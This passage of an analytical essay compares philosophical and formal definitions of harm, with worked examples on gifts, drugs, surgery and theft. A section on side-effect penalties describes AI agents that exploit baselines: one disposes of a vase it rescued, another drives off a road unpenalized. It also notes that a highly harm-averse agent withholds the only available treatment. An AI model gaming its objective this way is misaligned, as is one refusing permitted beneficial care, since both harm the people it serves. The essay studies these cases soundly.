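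The default-utility definition also implies that the first fan harmed Batman, if the default is a healthy life. If we remove her action but hold fixed that fans 2 to 99 did not give him a pill, the last fan gives him the strawberry pill and he is better off than he actually was, so H2 holds. H3 also holds, because if the first fan had not acted and nothing were held fixed, the second fan would have given him a pill and he would have been equally well off. The first fan therefore counts as *strictly* harming Batman by treating his disease. Path-specific harm produces this result only if someone chooses to let the last fan respond to the first fan's absence while the other ninety-eight do not.

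## Harming and merely failing to benefit

Bradley's other main objection to the counterfactual comparative account concerns omissions. Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin, who would have enjoyed them, but the Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Hanna quotes Bradley's objection: "Merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person."

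De Villiers-Botha points out that if every failure to provide a benefit counted as a harm, most of us would be harming most people most of the time, and asks why anyone should bother to avoid something so common.

### Replies from philosophers

In *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017), Feit accepts that Batman harmed Robin. He calls cases like this preventive harm and thinks we can explain away the feeling that nobody was harmed. He also argues that his view is compatible with several plausible positions on how much harm matters morally, but *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails. Feit still defends the CCA, and extends it, in his book *Bad things* (2023).

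Hanna also concludes that Batman harmed Robin. The Joker harmed Robin by preventing him from getting the clubs, and he did so only by changing Batman's mind. The Joker's persuasion and Batman's change of mind had the same effect on Robin, so if one harmed him, the other did too. Hanna thinks the harm was small. If the present had been a large sum of money, the harm would have been large, but Batman would not necessarily have had a strong reason to hand the money over, because the CCA does not determine how much a loss matters morally. Hanna suspects that we hesitate to call Batman's decision harmful because we apply the word more readily to acts we consider wrong or malicious.

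Hanna also denies that the CCA makes harm as common as critics fear. The account applies to events, and not giving someone a present isn't obviously an event. Deciding not to give one is an event, but it need not be harmful. Suppose Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Without that decision, Batman might have dithered or forgotten, and Robin would still have received nothing.

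De Villiers-Botha objects that this makes harm depend on how considerate people are. Batman may harm Robin if he considers saving him from drowning and decides against it, but not if the rescue never occurs to him, because then there is no event. She also thinks the Joker is irrelevant, since the CCA implies the same harm if Batman changes his mind unprompted. Hanna could reply that the effect on Robin is the same either way. De Villiers-Botha's objection to the Batmobile example is weaker. She argues that Robin would not have been better off in any nearby world for having missed out on the car, but Hanna needs only a nearby world where he also doesn't get it.

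Others limit what follows from the account. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (Klocksiem, 2022) distinguishes the existence of harm from responsibility for it. On this view, Robin suffers a harm, but Batman doesn't do it, because his causal role is passive and he has no obligation to hand over the clubs. *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) replies that if Batman does something that is a harm to Robin, then he does harm to Robin, just as someone who performs a kick kicks.

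In another case, Batman has two sets of golf clubs and gives Robin the slightly worse one, which is still very good. Otherwise he would have given Robin the better set. The counterfactual comparative account (CCA) implies that this gift harmed Robin. Klocksiem's distinction does not help, because Batman actively caused Robin to own the worse set. Duncan Purves's proposal has the same problem. It counts an event as harmful only if the event makes a person's level of well-being what it is, rather than merely allowing it.

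Bradley's own response is to stop using the concept of harm in moral theory. Johansson and Risberg keep the concept but abandon the CCA. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, they analyse harm as a negative influence on well-being.

### The same equation with different defaults

Both formal definitions use the default to separate harming from failing to benefit. Let A be 1 if Batman gives Robin the clubs and 0 if he keeps them, and let Y be 1 if Robin has them and 0 if he doesn't. The equation is Y = A, and Robin's utility is Y. In the actual case, Batman keeps the clubs, so both variables are 0.

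Richens and colleagues make "not giving" the default action. Batman took the default, so they compare his action with itself and find zero harm, whatever Robin's preferences are. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at 0, the utility of having no clubs. Their causal condition, H2, holds because keeping the clubs rather than giving them caused Robin to have none. But H1 requires an outcome below the default, and Robin's utility equals the default, so Batman did not harm him by their definition.

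With these defaults, both definitions are also correct about the case with two sets. Giving Robin the slightly worse set leaves him better off than giving him nothing, and above the default utility, so neither definition counts the present as a harm.

Richens and colleagues then change the story so that a clerk in a golf shop fails to hand over clubs that Bob has already paid for. The natural default is now that she gives him the clubs, and the harm is 1. In a variation by Beckers and colleagues, Batman is a professional golfer who has bought Robin, his longtime caddy, new clubs at the start of every season but doesn't this time. They also consider a diner who leaves no tip. American waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, whereas in some European countries nobody expects one.

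All these stories fit the same equation, with A = 1 if the person provides the clubs or the tip. If we give the recipients the same utilities too, both definitions give these results:

| What the person fails to provide | Default action | Default utility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clubs Batman might have given | not giving | 0 | 0 |
| Clubs Bob has paid for | giving | 1 | 1 |
| The caddy's yearly clubs | giving | 1 | 1 |
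| A tip in the United States | tipping | 1 | 1 |
| A tip in parts of Europe | not tipping | 0 | 0 |

Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the golf clubs and the tip have the same causal structure, so a definition needs something besides causal structure to tell such cases apart. Both groups see the freedom to change the default as an advantage.

Neither definition has a special rule for omissions. Richens and colleagues treat "not giving" as one more value of the action variable, and Beckers and colleagues allow an omission to be a cause. Beckers and colleagues mention someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and then doesn't. If the plants die, and the default is that they live, this person harmed the neighbour. But anyone else in the street who could have watered the plants also caused their death by not doing so. If the model includes these people's choices, the definition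 implies that they harmed the neighbour too, although they promised nothing.

### The club that would have deterred a robber

Richens and colleagues use a similar problem as a counterexample to the default-utility definition. In the version that Beckers and colleagues retell, Batman has no obligation to give Robin his golf clubs and decides not to. He doesn't know that Eve is planning to rob Robin and that she wouldn't dare if Robin were holding a club. Robin has no club, so Eve robs him.

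Suppose Robin's utility is 0 if Eve robs him and he has no clubs, 0.5 if she leaves him alone and he has no clubs, and 1 if she leaves him alone and he has the clubs. The relevant comparisons are:

| | Does Robin get the clubs? | Does Eve rob him? | Robin's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | no | yes | 0 |
| Eve decides against the robbery | no | no | 0.5 |
| Batman gives Robin the clubs | yes | no | 1 |

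Any acceptable definition must count the robbery as a harm. Under H1, this requires a default utility above 0. But then H1 also holds for Batman, since it depends only on Robin's outcome, not on who caused it. H2 holds for Batman too, because Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs. No contingency is necessary, so Batman strictly harmed Robin.

The amounts are even harder to accept. The formula takes the lower of the default and the best alternative's utility, and subtracts Robin's actual utility:

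| Default utility | Harm by Eve | Harm by Batman |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

At the most natural default, where Robin has no clubs and keeps his money, Batman harms him as much as Eve does by robbing him. At higher defaults Batman harms him more, because Eve's only alternative was to leave Robin alone, while Batman could also have given him the clubs. Under the default-action definition, Eve causes a harm of 0.5 if her default is not to rob him, and Batman causes a harm of 0 if his default is to keep the clubs.

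Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman harmed Robin. They argue that causing someone to lose his money to a robber is very different from causing him to have no golf clubs, and that their definition captures the difference. The default is the same whether or not Eve is nearby, but Robin falls below it only if she robs him. They add that this does not imply that Batman is to blame.

Some judgements about omissions support them. De Villiers-Botha thinks that a well-off person who refuses a starving person a life-saving meal may well harm them, and setting a single default at being adequately fed gives this result without any claim about duty. But the definition does not distinguish the person who refuses the meal from everyone else who could have provided one. If ten of Robin's friends could each have lent him a club, all ten strictly harmed him, each by as much as Eve did at the natural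 default. De Villiers-Botha feared that harm would be everywhere under the CCA. The default utility prevents this, but only for people at or above the default. When someone falls below it, everyone in the model who could have made them better off counts as harming them.

### A separate default for each agent

Beckers and colleagues allow the default utility to vary with context, but Batman and Eve act in the same context. One way to separate them is to give each agent their own default. Eve's would be 0.5, Robin's utility if she leaves him alone. Batman's would be 0, Robin's utility if Batman keeps the clubs and Eve carries out the robbery. H1 would then hold for Eve but not for Batman, as desired.

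This repair fails if Batman does something worse than keeping his clubs. Suppose he robs Robin before Eve gets there, and Eve then leaves Robin alone. Robin's utility is 0. Batman's default is also 0, because Eve would have robbed Robin if Batman had done nothing. H1 therefore fails and Batman's robbery counts as harmless, which is the preemption problem again. H2 still holds, since Robin keeps his money if we remove Batman's robbery and hold fixed that Eve did not rob him. But choosing a different contingency cannot make H1 true, because H1 depends only on the actual outcome and the default. Richens and colleagues can avoid the same result by blocking the path through Eve.

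A modeller could set Batman's default at 0.5 when he robs Robin and at 0 when he keeps the clubs. These defaults give the right verdicts, but only because the modeller has already decided which of Batman's acts can be harmful.

Separate defaults would also remove two advantages that Beckers and colleagues claim their definition has over the default-action definition. If an agent's default is the outcome of the expected action, taking that action never counts as harming anyone, even when a standard medicine causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. A single default level also applies to forest fires in the same way as to people, but it is unclear what separate default a fire should have.

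### Whether the default presupposes a duty

Beckers and colleagues correctly accuse Richens and colleagues of building obligations into the default action. Richens and colleagues make "not giving" the default for the giver because he has no ethical obligation to provide the clubs, and "giving" the default for the clerk because she is obliged to provide them. They also assign zero harm to a passer-by with no duty of care who leaves a dying patient untreated, but not to a doctor who withholds a drug that the guidelines require.

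The same charge applies to the default-utility definition. Beckers and colleagues set the default at having no clubs because nothing in the story suggests that Robin is "entitled to expect golf clubs". For the caddy and the waiter they appeal mainly to custom. Custom may seem more neutral, since what people usually receive is a matter of fact, but a modeller also has to consider what people are entitled to. Suppose Eve robs Robin every Friday. If custom alone sets the default, Robin's default on Fridays is to lose his money, so the robberies wrongly count as harmless. So would the conduct of a shop that routinely takes payment and delivers nothing.

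Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, looks for a neutral baseline, one in which the agent neither helps nor harms the person. This wording is circular because it uses the notion of harm. Immerman thinks the circularity is probably fine in a test for accounts of harm, though it can be a problem in an account itself. The paper also considers moral and descriptive ways to define neutrality without mentioning harm.

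The moral version of the baseline assumes that the agent fulfils every obligation but does nothing more. The clerk then hands over Bob's clubs and Batman keeps his own, so the baseline gives the expected verdicts. But it makes harm depend on duty, which Hanna opposes. A person who uses lethal force in justified self-defence breaches no obligation but still harms the attacker.

Immerman prefers the descriptive version, "worse than nothing", which compares an act with doing nothing to the person. This makes Batman's decision to keep the clubs harmless without appealing to duty. But a clerk who ignores Bob also does nothing to him, so her failure to hand over his clubs counts as harmless too. The baseline distinguishes robbing someone from not giving him a present, but it treats withholding a present the same as failing to deliver something he already owns.

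Neither formal definition is strictly circular, because the formulas don't mention duty or entitlement and yield an answer for any default the user enters. But an argument that relies on that answer can be circular. Suppose someone argues that the clerk ought to hand over the clubs because withholding them would harm Bob. If withholding them is harmful only because she owes them to him, the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Mill's principle that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others has the same problem, since we would have to know what people owe each other before we could apply it to omissions.

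Richens and colleagues could avoid the charge by treating the default only as part of the question, as they do when they compare it to the control treatment in a trial. Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, and no worse off than if Batman had kept them. Both statements are true and neither involves a duty, but they do not settle whether Batman harmed Robin. Beckers and colleagues complain that Richens and colleagues set out to answer that kind of question.

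The charge matters less when a contract or law has already established the duty. Bob's receipt shows that the clerk owed him the clubs, and the calculation can then show that her omission caused his loss and how large it was. The charge matters more when the duty itself is in dispute, as with the scan-reading system that missed an operable tumour. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, so one should compare the patient's death only with what could have happened under that policy. The family believes that a human would probably have found the tumour. Beckers and colleagues describe this as a disagreement about the default. If the family chooses a higher default because the hospital owed the patient a human reading, they can't then use the resulting verdict of harm to prove that duty.

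## Which alternative to compare with

The hospital and the family in the tumour case choose different comparisons, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several others. People who accept the same causal model can still reach different answers about harm if they choose different comparisons.

### Six comparisons for one patient

An invented case separates them. A woman has an infection, and her well-being is 0.7 on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Her doctor prescribes the antibiotic that the clinical guideline recommends. She has a rare allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen, and it damages her kidneys permanently, so her well-being drops to 0.3. The doctor had three alternatives:

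- Without treatment, the infection would have spread and left her at 0.5.
- A related antibiotic would have caused a worse reaction and left her at 0.1. The doctor would have prescribed it if she hadn't chosen the recommended one.
- An unrelated antibiotic would have cured her and left her at 1.

| Compared with | Well-being in that case | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Standard practice | 0.3 | 0 |
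| The nearest alternative (the related antibiotic) | 0.1 | 0 |
| The best available alternative | 1 | 0.7 |
| Any alternative | 0.1, 0.5 or 1 | up to 0.7 |
| Her state before treatment | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Critics of the counterfactual comparative account (CCA) usually have the nearest alternative in mind. Comparing with it makes the harm depend on the doctor's habits. If her second choice had been the unrelated antibiotic, the same injury would have counted as a harm of 0.7, but given her actual second choice, the CCA implies that the drug benefited the patient.

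Comparing with the best alternative avoids this but requires hindsight. The doctor could not have known that the unrelated antibiotic was right for this patient. This baseline also implies that a drug that leaves someone at 0.9 harms her if another would have left her at 1.

Checking whether any alternative would have been better gives the same yes-or-no answer as checking only the best one, because if any alternative is better than what happened, the best one is too. The default-utility definition of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern uses this test, but it also doesn't count losses above the default level and lets the investigator hold other facts fixed.

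Comparing her with her earlier state doesn't require imagining an alternative. But the infection would have caused half of the 0.4 decline anyway.

### The doctor who follows the guideline

Beckers and colleagues use the second row of the table to object to the default-action definition. If the default is to prescribe by the guideline, a doctor who follows the guideline takes the default action. The patient's outcome is then compared with the outcome of that same action, so under this definition the doctor can never harm anyone, however severe the allergic reaction.

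Richens and colleagues reply that this confuses two questions. In their version, a doctor follows the guideline by giving the harsh drug from the two-drug example, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. The question of whether the drug harmed her is about the drug's effect, regardless of what the doctor was supposed to do, so the right default is no treatment. The harm is then 0.5, since she had an even chance of surviving untreated. The guideline is the right default for a different case, in which a doctor ought to give the gentle drug but gives nothing, and the patient dies. Her death shows that her disease was fatal without treatment, and the gentle drug would have cured her with probability 0.6, so the harm is 0.6.

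They also deny that their definition treats the default action as harmless. The definition implies only that the default action is no worse than itself, just as a trial comparing a drug with itself would find no effect.

This reply answers the objection as far as a human investigator is concerned, because the wording of a question usually indicates which comparison is wanted. A designer who builds harm into a system's objective has no such wording to go by and must settle on a default beforehand. The choice can reverse the system's behaviour. The following table gives the expected harm of each option in the two-drug example under three different defaults:

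| Default | Harm of no treatment | Harm of the gentle drug | Harm of the harsh drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Gentle drug | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Harsh drug | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Both drugs save 80% of patients, so an agent with any aversion to harm picks the drug with the lower harm figure. If the default is no treatment, it picks the gentle drug, as doctors do. But it picks the harsh drug if the guideline recommends that drug and the designer makes it the default. A harm-averse agent then favours whatever doctors already do, including practices that a patient would want them to drop.

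Richens and colleagues also allow a random default, which could represent disagreement among doctors about treatment. If half of doctors give one drug and half give the other, the expected harm is 0.08 for both drugs, and the agent is indifferent between them.

They regard the question "was this action harmful?" as ambiguous until someone specifies a baseline. Norcross takes a similar view. He holds that the basic facts are only comparisons between acts, and that context determines the alternative. A coroner comparing the antibiotic with no treatment could then truthfully say that it harmed the woman, while a hospital auditor with the guideline in mind could truthfully say that it didn't. *Some Acts Really Harm* objects that someone who truthfully called an act a harming yesterday could have to admit today that it wasn't one. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross concedes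 that this is strange, but replies that some strangeness is to be expected from a radically different approach. The coroner and the auditor can avoid the puzzle by naming their baselines, but it is harder to avoid in a statute that prohibits "harm" without naming one.

### How one example yields two sets of figures

The default-action definition gives an expected harm of 0 for the gentle drug and 0.10 for the harsh one. Beckers and colleagues get 0.16 and 0.20. They again assume that the effects of the two drugs and the course of the untreated disease are independent, and they set the default utility to that of being cured.

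The gentle drug fails to save 20% of patients. Choosing it harms the 80% of them who could have tolerated the harsh drug, or 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all patients. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did.

The harsh drug kills 20% of patients. Some of them would also have died on the gentle drug and without treatment, but Beckers and colleagues count the harsh drug as the cause of all of these deaths, because it killed each patient before the disease could. If we hold fixed that the disease did not kill the patient, she would have lived without the drug. The harm is therefore 0.20.

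Beckers and colleagues trace the difference to three choices: how to define causation, whether to consider every alternative or only no treatment, and where to set the default. Changing these choices separately shows what each contributes:

| Alternatives considered | Other facts held fixed? | Default utility | Gentle drug | Harsh drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | no | cured | 0 | 0.10 |
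| No treatment | yes | cured | 0 | 0.20 |
| All | no | cured | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| All | yes | cured | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| All | yes | her fate if untreated | 0 | 0.10 |

The third row is a problem for anyone who wants to compare each drug with every alternative but keep the ordinary but-for test. The drugs tie, since each kills or fails to save 16% of patients when some other option would have saved them. They differ in the fourth row only because it uses the wider notion of causation.

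The last row shows that the default can account for the whole disagreement. If we set each patient's default to her utility without treatment, nobody who would have died of the disease can fall below it. The default-utility definition then gives the same figures as the default-action definition, even though it still involves comparing every alternative and holding facts fixed.

The figure of 0.16 also depends on how the harsh drug works. Beckers and colleagues find nothing to hold fixed that would save the 4% who die on the gentle drug and could not have tolerated the harsh one. Suppose instead that the survival rates are the same, but the harsh drug clears the disease in everybody and then kills a fifth of patients through an allergic reaction. A patient who dies on the gentle drug had no such reaction, so if we hold that fact fixed and switch her to the harsh drug, she lives. The gentle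 drug then harms all of the 20% of patients who die on it, the two drugs tie again, and the definition no longer explains why doctors prefer the gentle one.

Richens and colleagues have a more general objection to considering every alternative. For each type of patient, this measures harm against the best action for that type, even though the doctor can't tell the types apart. They accept this standard for a doctor who can tell them apart. But when a medicine works less well than its rival for some group of patients, people usually call it less beneficial for them, not harmful. Medical statistics also measure harm against a placebo or control group. For example, the "number needed to harm" is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to suffer a bad outcome.

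Medical practice supports using no treatment as the baseline, but it doesn't support assigning the gentle drug an expected harm of 0. Richens and colleagues note that calculating harm from trial results requires assuming that a patient's outcome on the drug is independent of her outcome without it. On that assumption, both drugs have an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The gentle drug's 0 comes from knowing that it does nothing when it fails.

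### Treating nobody

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is to give no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm. They argue that withholding treatment would then be preferable to giving the harsh drug, which conflicts with medical practice.

The premise is correct, and the inference holds for an agent that only minimises harm. Such an agent would rank no treatment (expected harm 0) above the harsh drug (0.10), although half of untreated patients die. On the default-utility definition, with being cured as the default, no treatment has an expected harm of 0.46, because half of untreated patients die and 92% of those would have survived on at least one of the drugs. An agent that minimises harm on this definition gives the gentle drug if it can and the harsh drug otherwise.

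But the agent Richens and colleagues propose maximises harm-penalized utility rather than minimising harm. It still prefers the harsh drug to no treatment as long as its harm aversion, λ, is below 3. The lives the drug saves count in the drug's favour, even though withholding it would not count as a harm.

The objection is still somewhat persuasive at higher values of λ, such as the 100 that Richens and colleagues used for aripiprazole. At that level, their agent would withhold the harsh drug even if it were the only treatment available. A rule that permits no expected harm would have the same result.

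Making the gentle drug the default would prevent this. Giving no treatment would then have an expected harm of 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the harsh drug, so the agent would prefer the harsh drug to no treatment for every λ ≥ 0. The hospital would have to keep measuring harm against a drug it had run out of, which seems reasonable if its patients were entitled to that drug but would be hard to justify otherwise.

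### Baselines for agents that keep acting

Researchers studying side effects faced the same choice several years earlier. A robot rewarded for moving boxes may break a vase on the way if its reward does not depend on the vase. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for side effects, but measuring them requires a baseline.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) bases the penalty on how easily the agent can reach each state of its environment. Breaking the vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2019) measures how well the agent can pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Its penalty applies to any change in this ability, whereas relative reachability penalises only decreases in reachability, much as the harm formula counts only losses.

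Three baselines were available, and each invites its own kind of bad behaviour:

- **The starting state.** The agent compares the world with how it was at the beginning. It incurs a penalty for changes it had nothing to do with, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and so has a reason to stop the clock.
- **Inaction.** The agent compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that rescues a vase, collects its reward and then disposes of the vase, because the vase would have been lost if the agent had done nothing.
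- **Stepwise inaction.** At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing from then on. Once it has rescued the vase, doing nothing would leave the vase intact, so disposing of it incurs a penalty.

Turner and colleagues adopted stepwise inaction partly because it accounts for how people respond to what the agent has already done. But Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that an agent with this baseline isn't penalized for side effects that doing nothing would also have caused. For example, a car on a bend will leave the road if the agent does nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for driving off the road on purpose. They suggested following the road as a better baseline for a car, but found it hard to define an equivalent that would work for every task.

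*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise version because it avoids penalising the effects of one action repeatedly and gives no penalty for doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues consider the lack of a penalty for doing nothing a defect in the case of a hospital.

The same faults would appear in medicine. A surgeon who saves a dying patient and then kills her leaves her no worse off than if he had never operated, so under the inaction baseline he does her no harm. Under the stepwise baseline, the killing counts in full. But if he walks out halfway through the operation and she bleeds to death, he has done nothing from that moment on, so the stepwise baseline gives a harm of zero. Comparing his conduct with standard practice counts both the killing and the walking out as harm.

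Richens and colleagues define harm for single actions and leave sequences of actions to later extensions. Those extensions will need a rule for when to reset the default, as well as a rule for choosing it.

### Letting the situation choose the comparison

Thieme argues that the CCA is wrong to compare every act with what the agent would otherwise have done. In his main example, Arya has a painful disease and must take exactly one of three drugs. A red drug would cure her. A weak blue drug would ease her symptoms but leave her with a life not worth living, and a useless blue drug would leave her even worse off. She doesn't know what the drugs do, and takes the weak one because she likes blue. If she hadn't taken it, she would have taken the useless one.

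The CCA implies that the weak drug benefited her overall. Thieme, following Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, finds this incompatible with two plausible principles. The first is that if an act benefits you overall, you have sufficient reason of self-interest to do it. The second is that you lack sufficient reason to choose a life not worth living when you could have a good one.

His alternative, the question-centred account, has four steps:

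1. List the outcomes that the agent could have brought about.
2. Divide them into those that are more like the best outcome for the person and those that are more like the worst.
3. Treat all the acts that lead to the better group as one broad act, and all the others as another.
4. Compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had performed the other broad act. The specific act counts as harmful or beneficial according to the result.

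For Arya, the broad acts are taking the red drug and taking a blue one. The weak drug, which is blue, harmed her because taking a blue drug left her worse off than taking the red one would have. The account is named after the question used to divide the outcomes, which is whether a life is close enough to the best available one to be worth wanting.

In the case of the woman with the infection, if likeness is judged by well-being alone, only the cure is closer to the best outcome than to the worst. The recommended antibiotic therefore harmed her, whatever the doctor would have prescribed instead. But this result depends on how bad the worst option is. Suppose the doctor could also have given her a poison that causes years of agony, with a well-being of −1. Her actual well-being of 0.3 is now closer to 1 than to −1, so the antibiotic falls into the better group and counts as a benefit. Doctors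 nearly always have some terrible option available, so someone has to decide which options to include in the comparison.

Thieme accepts a result of this kind in a case about investment. Claire buys shares in a company and loses a little, when she could have kept her existing investments and lost nothing. Investing in either of two other companies would have ruined her. He judges that the purchase benefited her overall, although it was not her most beneficial option. He also grants that the dividing line between the groups is vague, because similarity depends on trends in a person's well-being as well as its level.

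The account covers only acts by a single agent, and Thieme leaves groups and natural events to later work. If a thief takes Bob's golf clubs just before another thief would have, and she could not have stopped her rival, Bob would have lost them whatever she did, so the account classes the theft as neutral. It also implies that keeping a present harms the intended recipient, because keeping it leads to the worse of the only two outcomes. And because the account determines whether an act is harmful but not how harmful it is, a designer could not use it to calculate a harm penalty.

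### Returning to the earlier state

Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, proposes that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. This definition does not refer to alternative actions. He intends it as an account of harm in one respect, which could be used to build an account of overall harm.

Because this account requires causation, it does not count a drug that slows a progressive illness as harmful. The patient is worse off than last year, but the illness caused the decline. In the two-drug example, the gentle drug does no harm on this account, because the disease kills everyone who dies while taking it. The harsh drug harms the 20% whom it kills, including those who would have died anyway. The resulting harms of 0 and 0.20 match the second row of the earlier table and agree with the doctors' preference, without requiring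 a default action or a default utility.

Zhou does not commit to a theory of causation and relies on common-sense judgements about what caused what. A program would need a formal theory instead, which would bring back the disputes about what to hold fixed. Common sense also leaves it unclear whether a doctor who withholds a drug causes the patient's death.

The earlier-state comparison has more trouble with people who do not get worse. Suppose a patient at 0.7 would have recovered fully, but a badly chosen drug slows her recovery and she never gets above 0.9. She is never worse off than before, so by this standard the drug did not harm her, even though she would have been 0.1 better off with a better treatment. A doctor's mistake also does not count as harm if it causes someone who has been ill for years to miss a cure. Zhou's *What it means to suffer harm* defends the earlier-state comparison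 against the objection that a person can suffer harm without becoming worse off. Unruh's hybrid view also treats bad states as harms, so it counts the continued illness. It would count the slowed recovery only if something about life at 0.9 were bad in itself.

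## Whether harm needs a threshold

A patient who recovers to a utility of 0.9 instead of 1 is worse off, but hardly badly off. Under the default-utility definition, her doctor harmed her only if the default is above 0.9, because condition H1 requires an outcome below the default. Philosophers call an account of harm comparative if it defines harm in terms of being worse off, and non-comparative if it defines harm in terms of being badly off. On Unruh's hybrid view either is enough, whereas Beckers and colleagues require something like both, since H2 adds a comparison with an alternative.

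### A good enough outcome against a risky best one

A threshold distinguishes a shortfall from a missed bonus, so a waiter who gets the customary tip is not harmed even if the diner could have left more. It also affects choices under risk. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a doctor can either prescribe medication or operate. Medication keeps the patient stable but does not cure her (utility 0.5). Surgery kills her with probability p (utility 0) and otherwise cures her (utility 1). The expected utility of surgery is 1 − p, so a doctor who maximises expected utility operates whenever p is below 0.5.

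Suppose the default is 1 because the patient finds anything short of full health unacceptable. Medication then harms her by 0.5 if surgery would have cured her, and not at all if surgery would have killed her, so its expected harm is 0.5(1 − p). Surgery harms her only if it kills her, again by 0.5 because medication would have left her at 0.5, so its expected harm is 0.5p. (Beckers and colleagues give the two expected harms as 0.5 and p, which doesn't follow from their formula, but the ranking is the same.) Surgery has the lower expected harm whenever p is below 0.5, so minimising harm leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility.

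Now suppose the patient has taken the medication for some time and has got used to living with it, so that 0.5 is a reasonable default. Medication no longer harms her, while the expected harm of surgery is still 0.5p. If one patient in ten dies in surgery, the figures are:

| Default utility | Expected harm of medication | Expected harm of surgery | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | surgery |
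| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.05 | surgery |
| 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.05 | medication |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | medication |

Beckers and colleagues think this captures the idea that one shouldn't risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. Many patients reason this way, but the threshold makes the rule absolute. At a default of 0.5, a doctor who minimises harm refuses to operate even if surgery kills only one patient in a million. If surgery carried no risk, neither option would cause harm, and this doctor would have no reason to cure the patient.

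A default action can produce the same caution without a threshold. If medication is the default, its harm is 0 and the expected harm of surgery is 0.5p, as in the last row. But the agent that Richens and colleagues propose also weighs the benefit of a cure. At a death rate of one in ten, it operates unless its harm aversion is above 8.

There is some evidence that people judge outcomes against a shifting reference point. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people were offered the same possible payments with the same probabilities, but chose differently depending on whether the context was described as low-value or high-value. Rigoli and colleagues concluded that the context changes the utility function, but a change in the default utility would explain the results equally well. Neither explanation implies that losses above the reference point are harmless.

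### Victims who stay well off

Richens and colleagues object that someone who steals half of a lottery winner's prize harms the winner, although having half a jackpot is not a bad state. *Harm and causation* cites a similar case from the philosopher Matthew Hanser, in which an injury reduces a Nobel prize winner's mental abilities from exceptional to very good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a thief who takes a new convertible from a wealthy man's mansion. The owner stays above any plausible threshold, but most people would say the thief harmed him.

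A modeller can avoid this result by raising the lottery winner's default to the value of the whole prize. H1 then holds, and the harm is the half that the winner lost. But this default is what the winner owned before the theft, so it no longer marks a level below which people are badly off. Setting everyone's default at the maximum would also count all three losses as harms, but then a person who keeps a present would again harm the intended recipient.

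Raising the default works less well in another case from Richens and colleagues. Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and steals $K, and his colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him $K. Let Bob's utility be his balance in dollars, and let the default be the $1 he started with. His final balance is $1, which is not below the default, so H1 fails and the theft does not count as harm, however large K is.

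To find a default that gives a harm of K, we need the best alternative outcome. If we hold fixed that Eve gives Bob $K and remove the theft, he has 1 + K dollars. The harm is therefore min(d, 1 + K) − 1. For a theft of $100, this gives:

| Default utility | Harm by Alice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 50 |
| 101 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 |

The harm equals the full amount stolen only if the default is at least 1 + K. The modeller would have to assume that a man with $1 should expect to have $101, and would have to know the size of the theft before choosing the default used to measure the harm. A default of 101 also has the strange implication that Eve harmed Bob by giving him $100 if she could have given him $200. With the larger gift he would have ended up with $101, so the smaller one harmed him by $100, as much as the theft did.

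Beckers and colleagues reply that calling the theft harmful despite the reimbursement makes sense only if harm is a moral notion, closely related to blame. But no one is to blame when a storm destroys a $100 shed, and the owner's insurer still has to establish that the storm cost him $100 before reimbursing him.

A better reply is to measure Bob's well-being at an earlier time. *Harm and causation* takes this approach to another of Hanser's examples, the hero of *The Six Million Dollar Man*. An accident shatters his legs, and surgeons give him bionic ones that let him run faster than ever. Northcott argues that the accident was harmful if we are interested in the hero's well-being immediately afterwards, and beneficial if we are interested in it after the operation. Bob's balance is 1 − K after the theft but before the gift, so a default of 1 gives a harm of K. This solution fails if Eve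 learns of the theft in advance and pays Bob first, because his balance then never falls below $1. It also doesn't help with the lottery winner, who is above an ordinary default throughout.

### Defaults that nobody can reach

A default can also be higher than any available action can achieve, as in the earlier case of surgery that can prolong life but not restore health. Suppose the utilities are 1 for a healthy life (the default), 0.4 for a few more good years, 0.1 for death within months without surgery, and 0 for death on the operating table.

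The only alternative to a successful operation would have left the patient at 0.1, so H2 fails and the operation does no harm. If she dies during the operation, the surgeon did harm her, but only by min(1, 0.1) − 0 = 0.1. This amount covers the months she lost and excludes the healthy life she could never have had.

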